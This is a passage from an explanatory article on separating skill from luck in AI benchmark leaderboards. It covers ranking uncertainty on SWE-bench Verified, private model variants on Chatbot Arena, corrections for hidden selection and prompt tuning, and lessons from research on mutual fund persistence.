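| live-SWE, Claude 4.5 Opus | 79.2% | 78.3% | 1–6 |
| Sonar, Claude 4.5 Opus | 79.2% | 78.3% | 1–6 |
| TRAE, Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 78.2% | 1–7 |
| live-SWE, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 76.7% | 2–13 |
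| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 76.2% | 3–15 |

The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the resamples, and the third-place entry came first in 26.4%. Thirteen of the 173 entries belong to the top tier. The two entries tied for ninth have rank intervals from 5 to 21.

The top score rose 13 times during 2025, by a median of 0.8 points. Seven of those gains were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points. Some of the seven may have been real improvements, but their size alone isn't enough to establish that.

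Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined the leaderboard again in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, as it stood on 30 July 2026. The top score was still 396 of 500, or 79.2%. The submissions they analysed dated from 2023 to 2025, so these standings don't show how the newer models that lead other rankings in late 2026 compare with one another.

Liu and colleagues applied the exact McNemar test to each pair of neighbours in the top thirty. None of the 29 pairs differed significantly, and the smallest p-value was 0.545. Neighbours typically had scores one task apart and different results on about 61 tasks. The top ten all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, so only the other 164 can distinguish between them.

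The test can find differences when they are large enough. On a related benchmark with 2,294 tasks, where scores ranged from 0.2% to 52.6%, it separated 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs. Within the SWE-bench Verified top thirty, it separated no neighbouring pairs, but it did separate 194 of the 435 possible pairs, or 41 after a correction for the number of comparisons.

The size of the top tier depends heavily on the method. Liu and colleagues start a new tier at the first entry that differs significantly from the current tier's leader. This gives a top tier of 8 entries, or 19 if they correct for the number of comparisons. Xu and colleagues' top tier has 13 entries, but it grows to 15 with 90% rank intervals, 24 with 95% and 29 with 99%. The line between thirteenth and fourteenth place is therefore not a natural boundary, and at the conventional 95% level there are about two dozen possible leaders.

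Both analyses also leave out some sources of uncertainty. Xu and colleagues' theory treats the tasks as independent, but they come from only 12 code repositories. When the researchers let all the tasks from a repository vary together, the correction for inflation in the first-place score rose only from 1.12 to 1.16 points, but the top tier shrank from 13 entries to 4. The third-place entry then came first more often than either leader. With so few repositories, this is only a stress test, but it shows that the correction is much less sensitive than the tiers to the assumption of independence.

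Neither group reran the agents. The scatter across tasks in a single run already includes the noise from varying answers, as Wang's breakdown of the variance implies, so adding the full run-to-run variation would count that noise twice. But one run isn't enough to measure how much of the noise repeated runs would remove, or to detect a fault that affected the whole run.

Even a clear lead would not necessarily show that one *model* is better than another, since each entry combines a model with agent software. Liu and colleagues compared submissions that used the same model with different software. Scores for the same model had a median range of 15.6 points, while the entire top thirty spanned only 8.8. Which of two agent programs scored higher sometimes depended on the model. Development teams chose their own combinations, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the software. A fair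 test of the models would run them all with the same agent programs.

### Other benchmarks and the number of tasks

Xu and colleagues found similar problems on most of the 14 benchmarks. The correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded 1 point on seven of them. Twelve benchmarks had more than one entry in the top tier. The leaderboard snapshots show how well benchmarks of this size can separate models, but they date from August 2024 to April 2026, so they don't show which models lead today.

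| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Corrected | Entries in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |
| Tau2-Bench, airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.2% | 98.1% | 1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7% | 71.2% | 9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.8% | 77.3% | 3 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 |

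More tasks generally help separate the leading models, but the gap between them matters too. The telecom benchmark has a clear winner with only 114 tasks, though that result is fragile because the tasks cover just three kinds of issue. When Xu and colleagues let tasks of the same kind vary together, the correction rose from 0.18 to 1.05 points. AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge chooses between answers, is the closest of these benchmarks to a vote-based leaderboard. The analysis takes the judge's choices as given, so its small correction on AlpacaEval 2 doesn't rule out a biased judge.

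For a group of equally skilled leaders, the expected inflation of the top score shrinks at the same rate as the standard error, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, Xu and colleagues' estimate gives this rule:

tasks needed = (25.1 / acceptable inflation in points)²

Limiting inflation to 1 point requires about 630 tasks, to half a point about 2,500, and to a quarter of a point about 10,000. These figures assume that the field of entrants and the kind of task stay the same.

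Separating two particular models is a different goal. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives a formula for the number of questions that a paired test needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here δ is the gap to detect, ω² is the variance across questions in the true difference between the models, σ² is the variance from one model changing its answer to the same question, and K is the number of answers each model gives per question. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 0.05 significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the gap. With ω² = 1/9 and no variation in the answers, detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions. With the same ω², 198 questions and varying answers (σ² = 1/6 for both models), the smallest detectable gap is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten.

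The leaders on SWE-bench Verified are much closer than that. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, two entries disagreed on 54 tasks, which split 28 to 26, so they finished two tasks apart. To be statistically significant, the difference would have to exceed about 14 tasks (1.96 × √54). Since the difference grows in proportion to the number of tasks and the noise only with its square root, the benchmark would need to be 52 times as large, or about 26,000 tasks, for the same split to be significant. If the disagreements instead split 60 to 40, about 900 tasks would be enough.

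Removing the tasks that they all solve doesn't help separate the leaders. Liu and colleagues rescored the top thirty on only the 209 tasks that distinguished any of the top twenty. The spread of scores widened from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but the paired test still found no significant difference between models adjacent in the ranking, because the uninformative tasks had never affected its result. Evaluators need new tasks that expose real differences in ability, and they have to choose those tasks without checking which model does better on them, because otherwise their choice would decide the winner.

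### Other methods for ranks and winners

Xu and colleagues' rank intervals summarise how ranks varied across the resamples, but they aren't guaranteed to contain the true ranks of all the entries. Mogstad, Romano, Shaikh and Wilhelm developed confidence sets for ranks that can offer such a guarantee. Their method compares every pair of entries, correcting for the number of comparisons. An entry's best possible rank is one more than the number of entries that are significantly better, and its lowest possible rank is the total number of entries minus the number that are significantly worse. *csranks* (2024), which describes software for the method, applies it to countries' results in the PISA school tests.

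This stricter approach would make the order on SWE-bench Verified even less certain. Liu and colleagues' corrected tests could not separate the leader from any of the next 18 entries, so the leader's possible ranks would run from first to at least nineteenth.

Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey worked on a different problem, estimating the true score of whichever option came first. Their conditional method, as Berman and colleagues explain, accounts for the fact that we are looking at this option only because it won. It works well when the lead is large, but almost any true score could have produced a small lead, so the confidence interval can then become enormous.

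A 95% confidence interval that accounts for a model having been picked as the winner can be very wide when its lead is small. Suppose the winner scores 79.2% with a standard error of 1.8 points and leads an independent runner-up by 0.4 points. An approximation in *Post-Selection Inference for Partially Identified Parameters* (2024) puts the lower end of this conditional interval at about 49%. With a lead of 4 points, the lower end would be about 75%, close to the ordinary interval's 75.7%.

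To address this, Andrews and colleagues combine the conditional interval with a wider one designed to cover every possible winner at once. The resulting hybrid limits the interval's length, but *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) points out that it has a weaker guarantee. It is right 95% of the time averaged over all the winners that repeated contests might produce, whereas the conditional interval is right 95% of the time for the particular entry that won.

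Someone about to buy the winning model has reason to want the conditional guarantee. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) generally treats it as the goal but notes that it can be too strict for the data to establish almost anything. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) gives the example of a clinical trial, where judging drug A because it won requires a conditional guarantee, but tracking how well winning treatments do in general may not.

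In *Invidious Comparisons* (2020), Gu and Koenker treat a ranking as a set of related decisions and try to make the set as good as possible overall. They use empirical Bayes, the family of methods behind shrinkage, to learn from all the entrants at once. This suits an evaluator who cares more about getting a good shortlist than about being sure who is first.

### An unresolved order does not mean equal models

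A test that finds no significant difference may be too weak to detect one, and Liu and colleagues say that their tiers don't show equal ability. The two leaders on SWE-bench Verified each solved 18 tasks that the other failed, so their observed gap is zero. The standard error is 1.2 points, which makes the data compatible with either model being up to about 2.4 points better. To show that the two are practically equal, an evaluator would have to decide in advance how small a difference is negligible, then show that the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within that limit.

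Small real differences can also add up down a leaderboard. Model A may be indistinguishable from B, and B from C, while A is clearly better than C.

The observed order is still some evidence of which model is better. Xu and colleagues simulated two models with true scores of 50.5% and 50.0% on 500 tasks, and the better model won in about 57% of the simulations. Someone choosing between two otherwise identical models should pick the higher scorer, but a difference in price or speed could reasonably outweigh such a small advantage. For a company running a million similar tasks, though, a true difference of half a point means 5,000 more successes, which may justify a larger test.

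## How much do many entrants and unreported attempts inflate the top score?

Suppose 100 models are exactly as good as a baseline, and an evaluator tests each one at the 5% level for whether it beats the baseline. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one model passes is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. On average, five pass. A developer who announced only one passing result would seem to have good evidence, because its p-value doesn't account for the other 99 tests.

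Readers can count the entrants on a public leaderboard and correct for their number, but they will find it harder to correct for versions that a developer tried and never reported.

### Correcting for the tests you can see

The familywise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests, is 99.4% here. The Bonferroni correction keeps it at or below 5% by dividing the significance level by the number of tests, so with 100 tests, a p-value must be below 0.0005 to count as significant. This works whether or not the tests are independent, but it makes real differences hard to detect. If a model is truly 3 points better than the baseline and the standard error of the gap is 1.3 points, it has about a 75% chance of passing a single test at the 5% level and a 16% chance of passing the corrected one.

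Someone drawing up a shortlist can usually tolerate a few mistakes and may prefer to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of entrants declared skilled that in fact are not. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, published in 1995, does this in four steps:

1. Sort the n p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the p-value in position i a limit of 0.05 × i/n.
3. Find the last p-value that is at or below its own limit.
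4. Declare that entrant skilled, along with every entrant that has a smaller p-value.

Here are the limits for ten entrants:

| Position | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| 6–10 | 0.20 or more | 0.005 | 0.030–0.050 |

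Five entrants pass without correction, two with Bonferroni and four with Benjamini–Hochberg. If all ten entrants were unskilled, an average of 0.19 would pass a cutoff of 0.019, which is just under 5% of the four that pass with Benjamini–Hochberg. Raising the cutoff to 0.030 to include the fifth entrant would increase this to 0.3 out of five, or 6%. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, the third entrant would still pass with a p-value of 0.016, which is above its limit, because the fourth entrant's p-value is within its own limit.

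The calculation assumes that all ten entrants might be unskilled. If only half are, the false discovery rate is about 2.5%. Researchers studying investment funds have developed ways to estimate the share who are unskilled.

Correcting for multiple comparisons can leave few statistically significant differences between top-ranked submissions. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) took the top ten submissions on the public leaderboard of a photo-quality contest run by Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions. They compared the leader with each of the other nine on data that had not been used to choose the ten. After a Bonferroni correction, the leader differed significantly only from the submissions in eighth and ninth place.

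### What correlation changes

Tests on a leaderboard are rarely independent. If 100 models are compared with the same baseline and the baseline has an unlucky run, all 100 look better. Subtracting the same baseline score from each model's score makes their margins correlate at 0.5, even when the models' own errors are unrelated and as large as the baseline's.

At a correlation of 0.5, the chance of at least one false positive among the 100 models falls from 99.4% to about 56%. At 0.9 it is about 19%. The average number of false positives is still five, but they are concentrated in fewer leaderboards. At 0.5, about 44% of leaderboards would have none, and the rest would average about nine.

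Bonferroni is therefore stricter than it needs to be when entrants are alike. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and for many kinds of positive correlation, but it describes an average over many leaderboards. When errors are correlated, most shortlists may contain no mistakes while a few consist mostly of mistakes. A stricter version that allows for any kind of dependence divides each limit by 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/10, or 2.93, which would leave only one discovery in the example.

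### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Xu and colleagues estimate that luck adds 0.9 points to the top score on SWE-bench Verified. This estimate accounts for selection among the 173 published entries, but not for selection by developers who may have tested several versions privately and submitted the best.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this practice on Chatbot Arena, as Arena was then called. From January to March 2025, the researchers used a script to collect 5,864 of the site's anonymous match-ups, asking the models what they were and who had trained them. They linked 64 unreleased models to ten organisations. Of these, Meta had 27 on the main leaderboard, all in March, shortly before it released Llama 4. Google had ten and Amazon seven. A smaller search of the site's image leaderboard found another 16 from Meta.

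These counts depend on the models' answers about who made them, which can be wrong. For example, routing systems built by Arena's own team gave answers that pointed to OpenAI or Google. At least four of the 27 attributions to Meta rest on four answers or fewer. But the researchers couldn't identify 14 other private models, so the true numbers may be higher. They also had no access to the private variants' scores, so nobody outside Meta and Arena can calculate how much Meta gained.

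To measure the effect directly, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to the leaderboard. Several of them worked at Cohere, which competed on the leaderboard. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

The first gap is ordinary noise. Each copy had a margin of error of about 21 points, so its standard error was about 11, and two identical copies would typically score about 12 points apart. The second gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so some of it may be a real difference between the versions.

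### How large was the advantage?

Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain from private testing, but they report inconsistent figures, about 50 points from testing 20 variants in one place and about 100 points from testing ten in another. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, the leaderboard's operator, objects that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve with an arbitrary spread, and that the spread determines the size of the gain. The best of 20 draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a 50-point gain implies a spread of about 27 points. A 100-point gain from ten draws implies about 65.

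LMArena's own simulation, based on real votes, found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. This is plausible, because Arena's current margins of error imply a standard error of about 6 points at 3,000 votes, and the best of 50 equally good variants should gain 2.25 times that on average, or about 14 points. The simulated gain is larger than the 7-point gap between the top two models on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026, though LMArena calls it minimal.

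The two sides also disagree about what counts as inflation. In an accompanying technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operator objects that the simulation mixes real differences between variants with noise. If one variant really is better, choosing it helps users, and the operator argues that finding the best model is part of a benchmark's job. That argument works when the developer releases the variant it tested. Singh and colleagues reply that the site didn't guarantee that the version on the leaderboard matched the one available to customers. A developer with many attempts can also overtake one that has better models on average but submits only once.

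LMArena is right that fresh votes dilute the luck, but they do so slowly if the original votes still count. An 11-point excess after 3,000 votes would shrink to 6.6 points after 2,000 fresh votes and to about 2.5 after 10,000. LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would label the score "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes. Counting only votes cast after the developer chose the model would remove the excess immediately.

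LMArena said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit variants if there was capacity, and that Cohere had tested nine since the start of 2025. In an earlier response, it had said that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. The software developer Simon Willison objected that developers could still use the scores to choose which model to release and leave the other scores unpublished. Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit each developer to perhaps three variants at a time.

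Providers also collect data through private variants. When Singh and colleagues ran three variants instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, and its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The training brought limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge instead of human votes. If the gain carries over to the live site, new votes won't remove it, because the model will be better at the kind of prompt Arena's visitors write.

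### How many hidden attempts could a lead survive?

A reader who sees one published score doesn't know how many variants the developer tried or how similar they were. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) therefore calculates how many hidden variants a developer could have tried before a published lead stopped being statistically significant.

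They start from the selected margin, which is the best variant's score minus the score of a fixed competitor. The hypothesis they test is that none of the developer's variants is truly better than the competitor. Under that hypothesis, a large margin is most likely when every variant is exactly as good as the competitor, so they use that case to set the threshold. If z is the margin divided by its standard error and k is the number of variants, the chance of a margin above z is:

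1 − average over G of Φ((z − √r × G)/√(1 − r))^k

G is the luck that all the variants' margins share, which follows a standard normal distribution, and Φ gives the probability that a standard normal value falls below a number. Once G is fixed, the margins are independent, so the kth power is the chance that they all stay below z. The correlation between margins is r:

r = (1 + ρ_w − 2ρ_b)/(2 − 2ρ_b)

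Here ρ_w is the correlation between two variants' scores, and ρ_b is the correlation between a variant's score and the competitor's. When ρ_b is 0.5, r equals ρ_w.

The sensitivity curve shows the largest k at which this probability stays at or below 5%, for each assumed value of ρ_w. The leader on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of openly downloadable models, was 2.61 standard errors ahead of its competitor. For that lead, the limit is 13 hidden variants if every pair of them correlates at 0.42 or more, and 17 if every pair correlates at 0.56 or more. The Bonferroni correction, which makes no assumption about correlation, gives a limit of 11. The inputs are estimates, and when Yang and Chen allowed for errors in them, the limit at 0.56 fell from 17 to 8.

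The assumed correlation has to be a minimum over all pairs of models in a family, not an average. If a family contained 26 near-copies and one very different model, its average correlation would be high, but the different model would still give the developer a second chance at a lucky score.

Yang and Chen find that 27 variants with ρ_b at 0.5 require the same threshold as 5 to 19 independent attempts, depending on how similar the variants are. A lead would then have to exceed about 2.3 to 2.8 standard errors, instead of the 1.64 that a single one-sided test requires.

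### Measuring the right correlation

The relevant correlation is between variants' errors on the score that decides the ranking, but it is easy to measure a different one, as Yang and Chen show. They trained five variants of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and tested them on MMLU, which has 14,042 general-knowledge questions, and GSM8K, which has 1,319 mathematics problems. When they pooled all the questions, pairs of variants typically had a correlation of 0.90.

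But the Open LLM Leaderboard gives its benchmarks equal weight, however many questions each contains. GSM8K is much shorter than MMLU, so its score is noisier, and it contributed 91% of the variance of the combined score. The variants' results correlated at 0.94 on MMLU but only 0.40 on GSM8K. Weighting these correlations by each benchmark's share of the variance gives 0.91 × 0.40 + 0.09 × 0.94, or about 0.45, close to the 0.46 that Yang and Chen measured for the combined score.

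Suppose a developer has 27 equally good variants, each with a standard error of 1.5 points, and publishes the highest score. The expected maximum of 27 independent draws is 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. Luck that all the variants share cancels out, as shared difficulty does, so the expected gain is:

gain = 2.0 × 1.5 × √(1 − correlation)

| Correlation between variants' scores | Expected gain from luck (points) |
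|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 |
| 0.46 | 2.2 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.92 | 0.85 |

Using the pooled figure of 0.90 in place of 0.46 would make the gain look less than half as large as it is.

For the last row, Yang and Chen used the same five variants but redrew whole subjects from MMLU's 57 instead of single questions. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.92 because MMLU's score became much less certain and made up more of the variance. The 0.46 figure is appropriate for a claim about new questions in the same subjects, or 0.92 if the claim should also extend to new subjects.

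The correlations also depended on the training method. In families that the researchers fine-tuned on example answers, typical correlations for the combined score ranged from 0.42 to 0.58. A family trained on preferences between pairs of answers had a typical correlation of 0.81, because that training changed the model very little.

If the 27 variants also differ in skill, part of the gain is real, as LMArena argues. With a correlation of 0.46 and a skill spread of 1 point, the winner should score about 3.0 points above the average variant. About 1.3 of those points would come from skill and 1.6 from luck.

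### An audit of 394 claims

Yang and Chen applied their method to the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, using results for 395 models on 28,659 questions. In 391 of the 394 pairs of neighbouring models, the higher model's lead wasn't statistically significant, even before any correction for hidden variants. The typical lead was only 0.17 standard errors. The exact order is therefore unreliable, but small gaps are expected between neighbours in a list of nearly 400 models, so we can't conclude much about models further apart.

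Hidden variants can change the conclusion only for the other three leads. If each developer had tried 27 variants with correlations of at least 0.56, two of the three would no longer be significant. In the third, the competitor is so similar to the winner that the statistical model doesn't apply, but the lead remains significant after a Bonferroni correction. On the leaderboard's second version, the fourth-place model's lead of 3.01 standard errors passed every check.

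The developers on this leaderboard may not have tested any hidden variants. Yang and Chen take the number 27 from Chatbot Arena and use it only as a reference point. The first version's leader has a lead that would survive 27 attempts only if the variants correlated at 0.69 or more, or at 0.85 or more with all the adjustments for estimated inputs. The highest minimum correlation they found in 12 public model families was 0.79, but models in a private family could be more alike than those in any of these.

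A leaderboard could reduce the guesswork by asking each developer how many candidates it tested. Yang and Chen would also ask for a record showing that the developer finalized its list of candidates before seeing any scores, because their guarantee doesn't cover variants developed in response to benchmark feedback.

### Repeated tuning on one test set

Feedback lets a developer do much more than pick the luckiest of several finished models. Blum and Hardt demonstrate this with an attack that requires no skill. In a contest to predict yes-or-no labels, the attacker submits many sets of random guesses, keeps those that score at least 50%, and predicts each label by a majority vote of the kept sets.

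With 4,000 labels and 1,000 random submissions, the best single submission would score about 52.6% by luck. A majority vote of the submissions that scored above 50% would score about 61%, because each is right slightly more often than wrong on the hidden labels and the vote combines these small advantages. On labels that didn't count towards the scores, the vote would still get about half right.

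Kaggle's usual defence is to calculate the public leaderboard from one part of the test data and the final ranking from another. That protects the final ranking, but public scores can still drift upwards. Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm limits what entrants learn from each submission:

1. Compare the new submission with the entrant's best one so far.
2. If it is better by more than a set margin, show the new score.
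3. Otherwise, show the old score again.

In the version that needs no tuning, the margin is one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. If an entrant's best score is 75% and that standard error is 1.3 points, the leaderboard still shows 75% after a submission that scores 76%, but shows 77% after one that scores 77%. This keeps the entrant from exploiting tiny changes in the score.

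With k submissions and n test examples, the leaderboard's maximum error under the Ladder grows no faster than the cube root of log(k)/n. With ordinary scoring, the attack produces an error that grows like √(k/n). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the Ladder's error bound by 1.26 and the attack's error by 10.

Blum and Hardt also reran the photo-quality contest with the Ladder, using 1,785 real submissions. Only a few places in the top ten changed, and the differences weren't statistically significant. The Ladder's protection weakens when one person controls several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A developer that enters variants under separate names could weaken the protection in the same way.

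In practice, Kaggle contestants seem to have overfitted to the public leaderboard very little. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and final scores in 120 Kaggle competitions. In the 34 they could examine most closely, the average difference was usually within 2 points and about as likely to be negative as positive. One competition with more than 35,000 submissions showed no sign of overfitting. Among the top 10% of submissions, two of the four largest competitions showed gaps of about 1 point, and only one of those gaps was in the direction that overfitting would produce.

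Five competitions had larger gaps, but they had very small test sets or did not split their data at random. One had only 90 public examples, and another drew all its data from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum, 20 times the size of SWE-bench Verified.

Similarity between entrants may be part of the explanation. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that image-recognition models made largely the same predictions. This makes a test set last longer, for the same reason that correlated variants gain less from selection. Another explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that contestants who use the test set only to check whether a new model is clearly better than their last one are in effect following the Ladder's rule.

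This history is only partly reassuring for current AI benchmarks. The competitions had large test sets and fresh data for the final ranking, and people designed the entries. Many AI benchmarks have a few hundred tasks and no second test set, and software can now try large numbers of prompts automatically.

### Correcting scores after automatic tuning

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, developed a method called SIREN for systems that software has tuned in this way. It starts after the tuning has ended:

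1. Freeze the shortlist of candidate prompts that the tuning produced.
2. Take a set of questions that played no part in the tuning and split it in half at random.
3. Score the candidates on one half and give higher scorers more weight.
4. Use those weights to average the candidates' scores on the other half.
5. Repeat with new splits, ten in the main experiments, and average the results.

A bootstrap then estimates the uncertainty, including uncertainty from choosing the weights. Gradual weights help because a strict choice of one winner can flip when two candidates are nearly tied. In simulations of near-ties, 95% intervals contained the right value as little as 89.8% of the time with a strict choice, and 93.7% to 96.0% of the time with gradual weights.

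Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on 11 openly available models, using mathematics and law questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. They tuned the prompts with random search and with a tool called DSPy. Reporting the score of the highest-scoring prompt gave results 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value on average, while SIREN's results were within 0.2 points of it.

However, much of that difference isn't luck. The reference value uses SIREN's own weights, which are nearly equal at the setting used in the experiments. A prompt that scores 35% gets only about 5% more weight than one that scores 30%. The comparison is therefore roughly between the best prompt and the average prompt, which may differ in real quality.

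Zhang and colleagues also tried picking a single winner on one half of the questions and scoring it on the other, which avoids most of the luck. Comparing this with the simple method gives a better idea of the winner's curse:

| Questions and tuning method | Highest score, points above reference | Winner scored on other half, points above reference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | 3.06 | 2.25 | 0.81 |
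| Mathematics, DSPy | 1.43 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Law, random search | 1.90 | 1.17 | 0.73 |
| Law, DSPy | 1.01 | 0.08 | 0.93 |

By this measure, luck adds 0.7 to 0.9 points. That may be slightly too high, because a prompt chosen using half the questions is sometimes a worse one.

This distinction can change whether tuning appears to have helped. The model Yi-1.5 scored 19.6% in mathematics with its default prompt. In one DSPy run, the highest-scoring tuned prompt reached 21.4%, while SIREN's estimate was 19.3%, which would mean that tuning had slightly lowered performance. But choosing the best prompt on one half of the data and scoring it on the other half gave 21.1%, so a user who planned to deploy the single best prompt could still expect an improvement.

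## What did research on investment funds learn about separating skill from luck?

The investment fund industry, like AI leaderboards and forecasting contests, has many similar competitors, noisy results and a public that looks mostly at the winners. By January 2005 the United States had more than 4,500 mutual funds that invested in shares (Kosowski, Timmermann and colleagues, 2005, *Can Mutual Fund "Stars" Really Pick Stocks?*). With so many funds, some will beat the market by a wide margin through luck alone, and most funds have only a few years of returns to judge them by.

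### Alpha and the time it takes to measure

A fund can earn more than the market simply by taking more risk. Cochrane and Moskowitz point out in *Luck versus Skill* that investors could do this without a manager, by borrowing money to buy an index fund that holds the whole market. Researchers therefore take the fund's return and subtract what a passive investment with the same market exposure would have earned. They call the remainder alpha.

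Suppose the stock market earns 10 percentage points more than cash in a year, and a fund usually moves 1.2% for every 1% the market moves. A passive investment with the same exposure would earn 12 points more than cash. If the fund earned 13 points more, its alpha is 1 point.

The information ratio is a fund's annual alpha divided by the volatility of the returns that its benchmark doesn't explain. To test whether alpha differs from zero, researchers divide the estimate by its standard error, which gives the t-statistic. A value of about 2 is conventionally significant. For a given information ratio, the t-statistic grows with the square root of time, as Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, note:

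t-statistic = information ratio × √years

A fund with an information ratio of 0.5 needs about 16 years to reach a t-statistic of 2, since 0.5 × √16 = 2. If an investor noticed the fund only because it was the best of 100, a one-sided Bonferroni correction would raise the threshold to 3.29 and the time needed to 43 years.

A single year's ranking of funds contains very little information about skill. Swedroe, in *Sorting Luck From Skill*, cites research that attributes about 92% of the variation in performance between funds to noise. One year's results would then have a reliability of about 0.08, and by the Spearman–Brown formula, reaching 0.5 would take 11 or 12 years of results. Investors have to wait for more data, but AI evaluators can often get it by writing more tasks or running the model again.

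### Do winning funds keep winning?

The most direct test is to rank funds in one period and check their ranks in the next. *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance* (Carhart, 1997) followed 1,892 US share funds from 1962 to 1993. Each January, Carhart sorted the funds into ten groups by the previous year's return and tracked the groups for the next 12 months. The best group beat the worst by 24 percentage points in the ranking year and by 8 in the following year.

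A third of the gap had carried over, which looks like substantial skill. But Carhart could explain most of it in other ways:

| Explanation | Points per year |
|---|---|
| Types of shares held | 4.6 |
| Differences in fund expenses | 0.7 |
| Differences in trading costs | 1.0 |
| Unexplained | 1.7 |

The most important shares were those that had risen over the previous year. Such shares tended to keep rising for a while, an effect known as momentum, so a fund that happened to own many of them would do well two years running. Funds that appeared to pursue momentum deliberately did no better, probably because the cost of frequent trading wiped out the gains.

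Nearly all of the unexplained part came from the very worst funds. Only 0.1 points of the 5.4-point gap between the best and second-worst groups remained unexplained. More than 80% of the funds in the top group left it within a year, compared with the 90% expected by chance. Bad performance therefore persisted more clearly than good performance.

Even the partial persistence of good returns seems to have disappeared. Choi and Zhao (2021), in *Did Mutual Fund Return Persistence Persist?*, reproduced Carhart's results for 1963 to 1993 but found no significant persistence from 1994 to 2018.

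Carhart's breakdown also matters for AI leaderboards. A model's steady rank across rounds rules out one kind of luck, but it could come from skill or from an advantage the rounds share, such as leaked answers or a biased judge.

The financial index company S&P Dow Jones Indices publishes persistence figures every year. In the latest edition, with data to December 2025, Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues, in *U.S. Persistence Scorecard*, report these results for funds that invest in large US companies:

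| Starting group | Must stay there through | Share that did | Chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarter in 2023 | 2025 | 28.9% | 6.25% |
| Top half in 2023 | 2025 | 49.4% | 25% |
| Top quarter in 2021 | 2025 | 0% | 0.4% |
| Top half in 2021 | 2025 | 4.5% | 6.25% |

Ganti and colleagues take the five-year figures as evidence that outperformance usually comes from luck. The zero in the third row is weak evidence by itself, because fewer than one of the 164 funds in that group would be expected to remain by chance. It is more surprising that none of the 164 stayed in the top quarter through 2023, since about ten would be expected to do so by chance.

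Repeat rates were far above those in the last column in one period and far below them in another, probably because funds with similar holdings rise and fall together. If each fund's luck were independent, the rates would be close to those in that column. Small-company funds show the same pattern over longer periods. Of those in the top quarter for 2015–2020, 58% were in the bottom quarter for the next five years and fewer than 3% were in the top quarter again.

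A hundred funds with the same investment style can therefore provide little more evidence than one. The same applies to AI systems built on the same underlying model, whose scores may all rise or fall together when a benchmark's mix of tasks changes.

Weak persistence doesn't prove that skill is absent either. With a reliability of 0.08, and assuming normal distributions, a fund in the top half one year would have about a 52.5% chance of being there the next. Distinguishing that from 50% would take about 1,500 independent winning funds. Fama and French (2010) also object in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* that persistence tests often sort funds on so little data that the groups are mostly noise.

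### The funds that disappear

By the end of 1993, about a third of the funds Carhart studied had stopped operating. Many commercial databases listed only the survivors, so Carhart recovered the missing returns from old magazines, newspapers and printed reports. Leaving out failed entrants makes the rest look too good, an error called survivorship bias.

Suppose 1,000 funds have no skill and an average alpha of zero, and luck moves their annual results by 5 points in either direction. If the worst 200 close at the end of the year, the other 800 will have averaged an alpha of about 1.75 points for that year. A researcher who studied only those 800 would conclude that the typical manager could beat the market.

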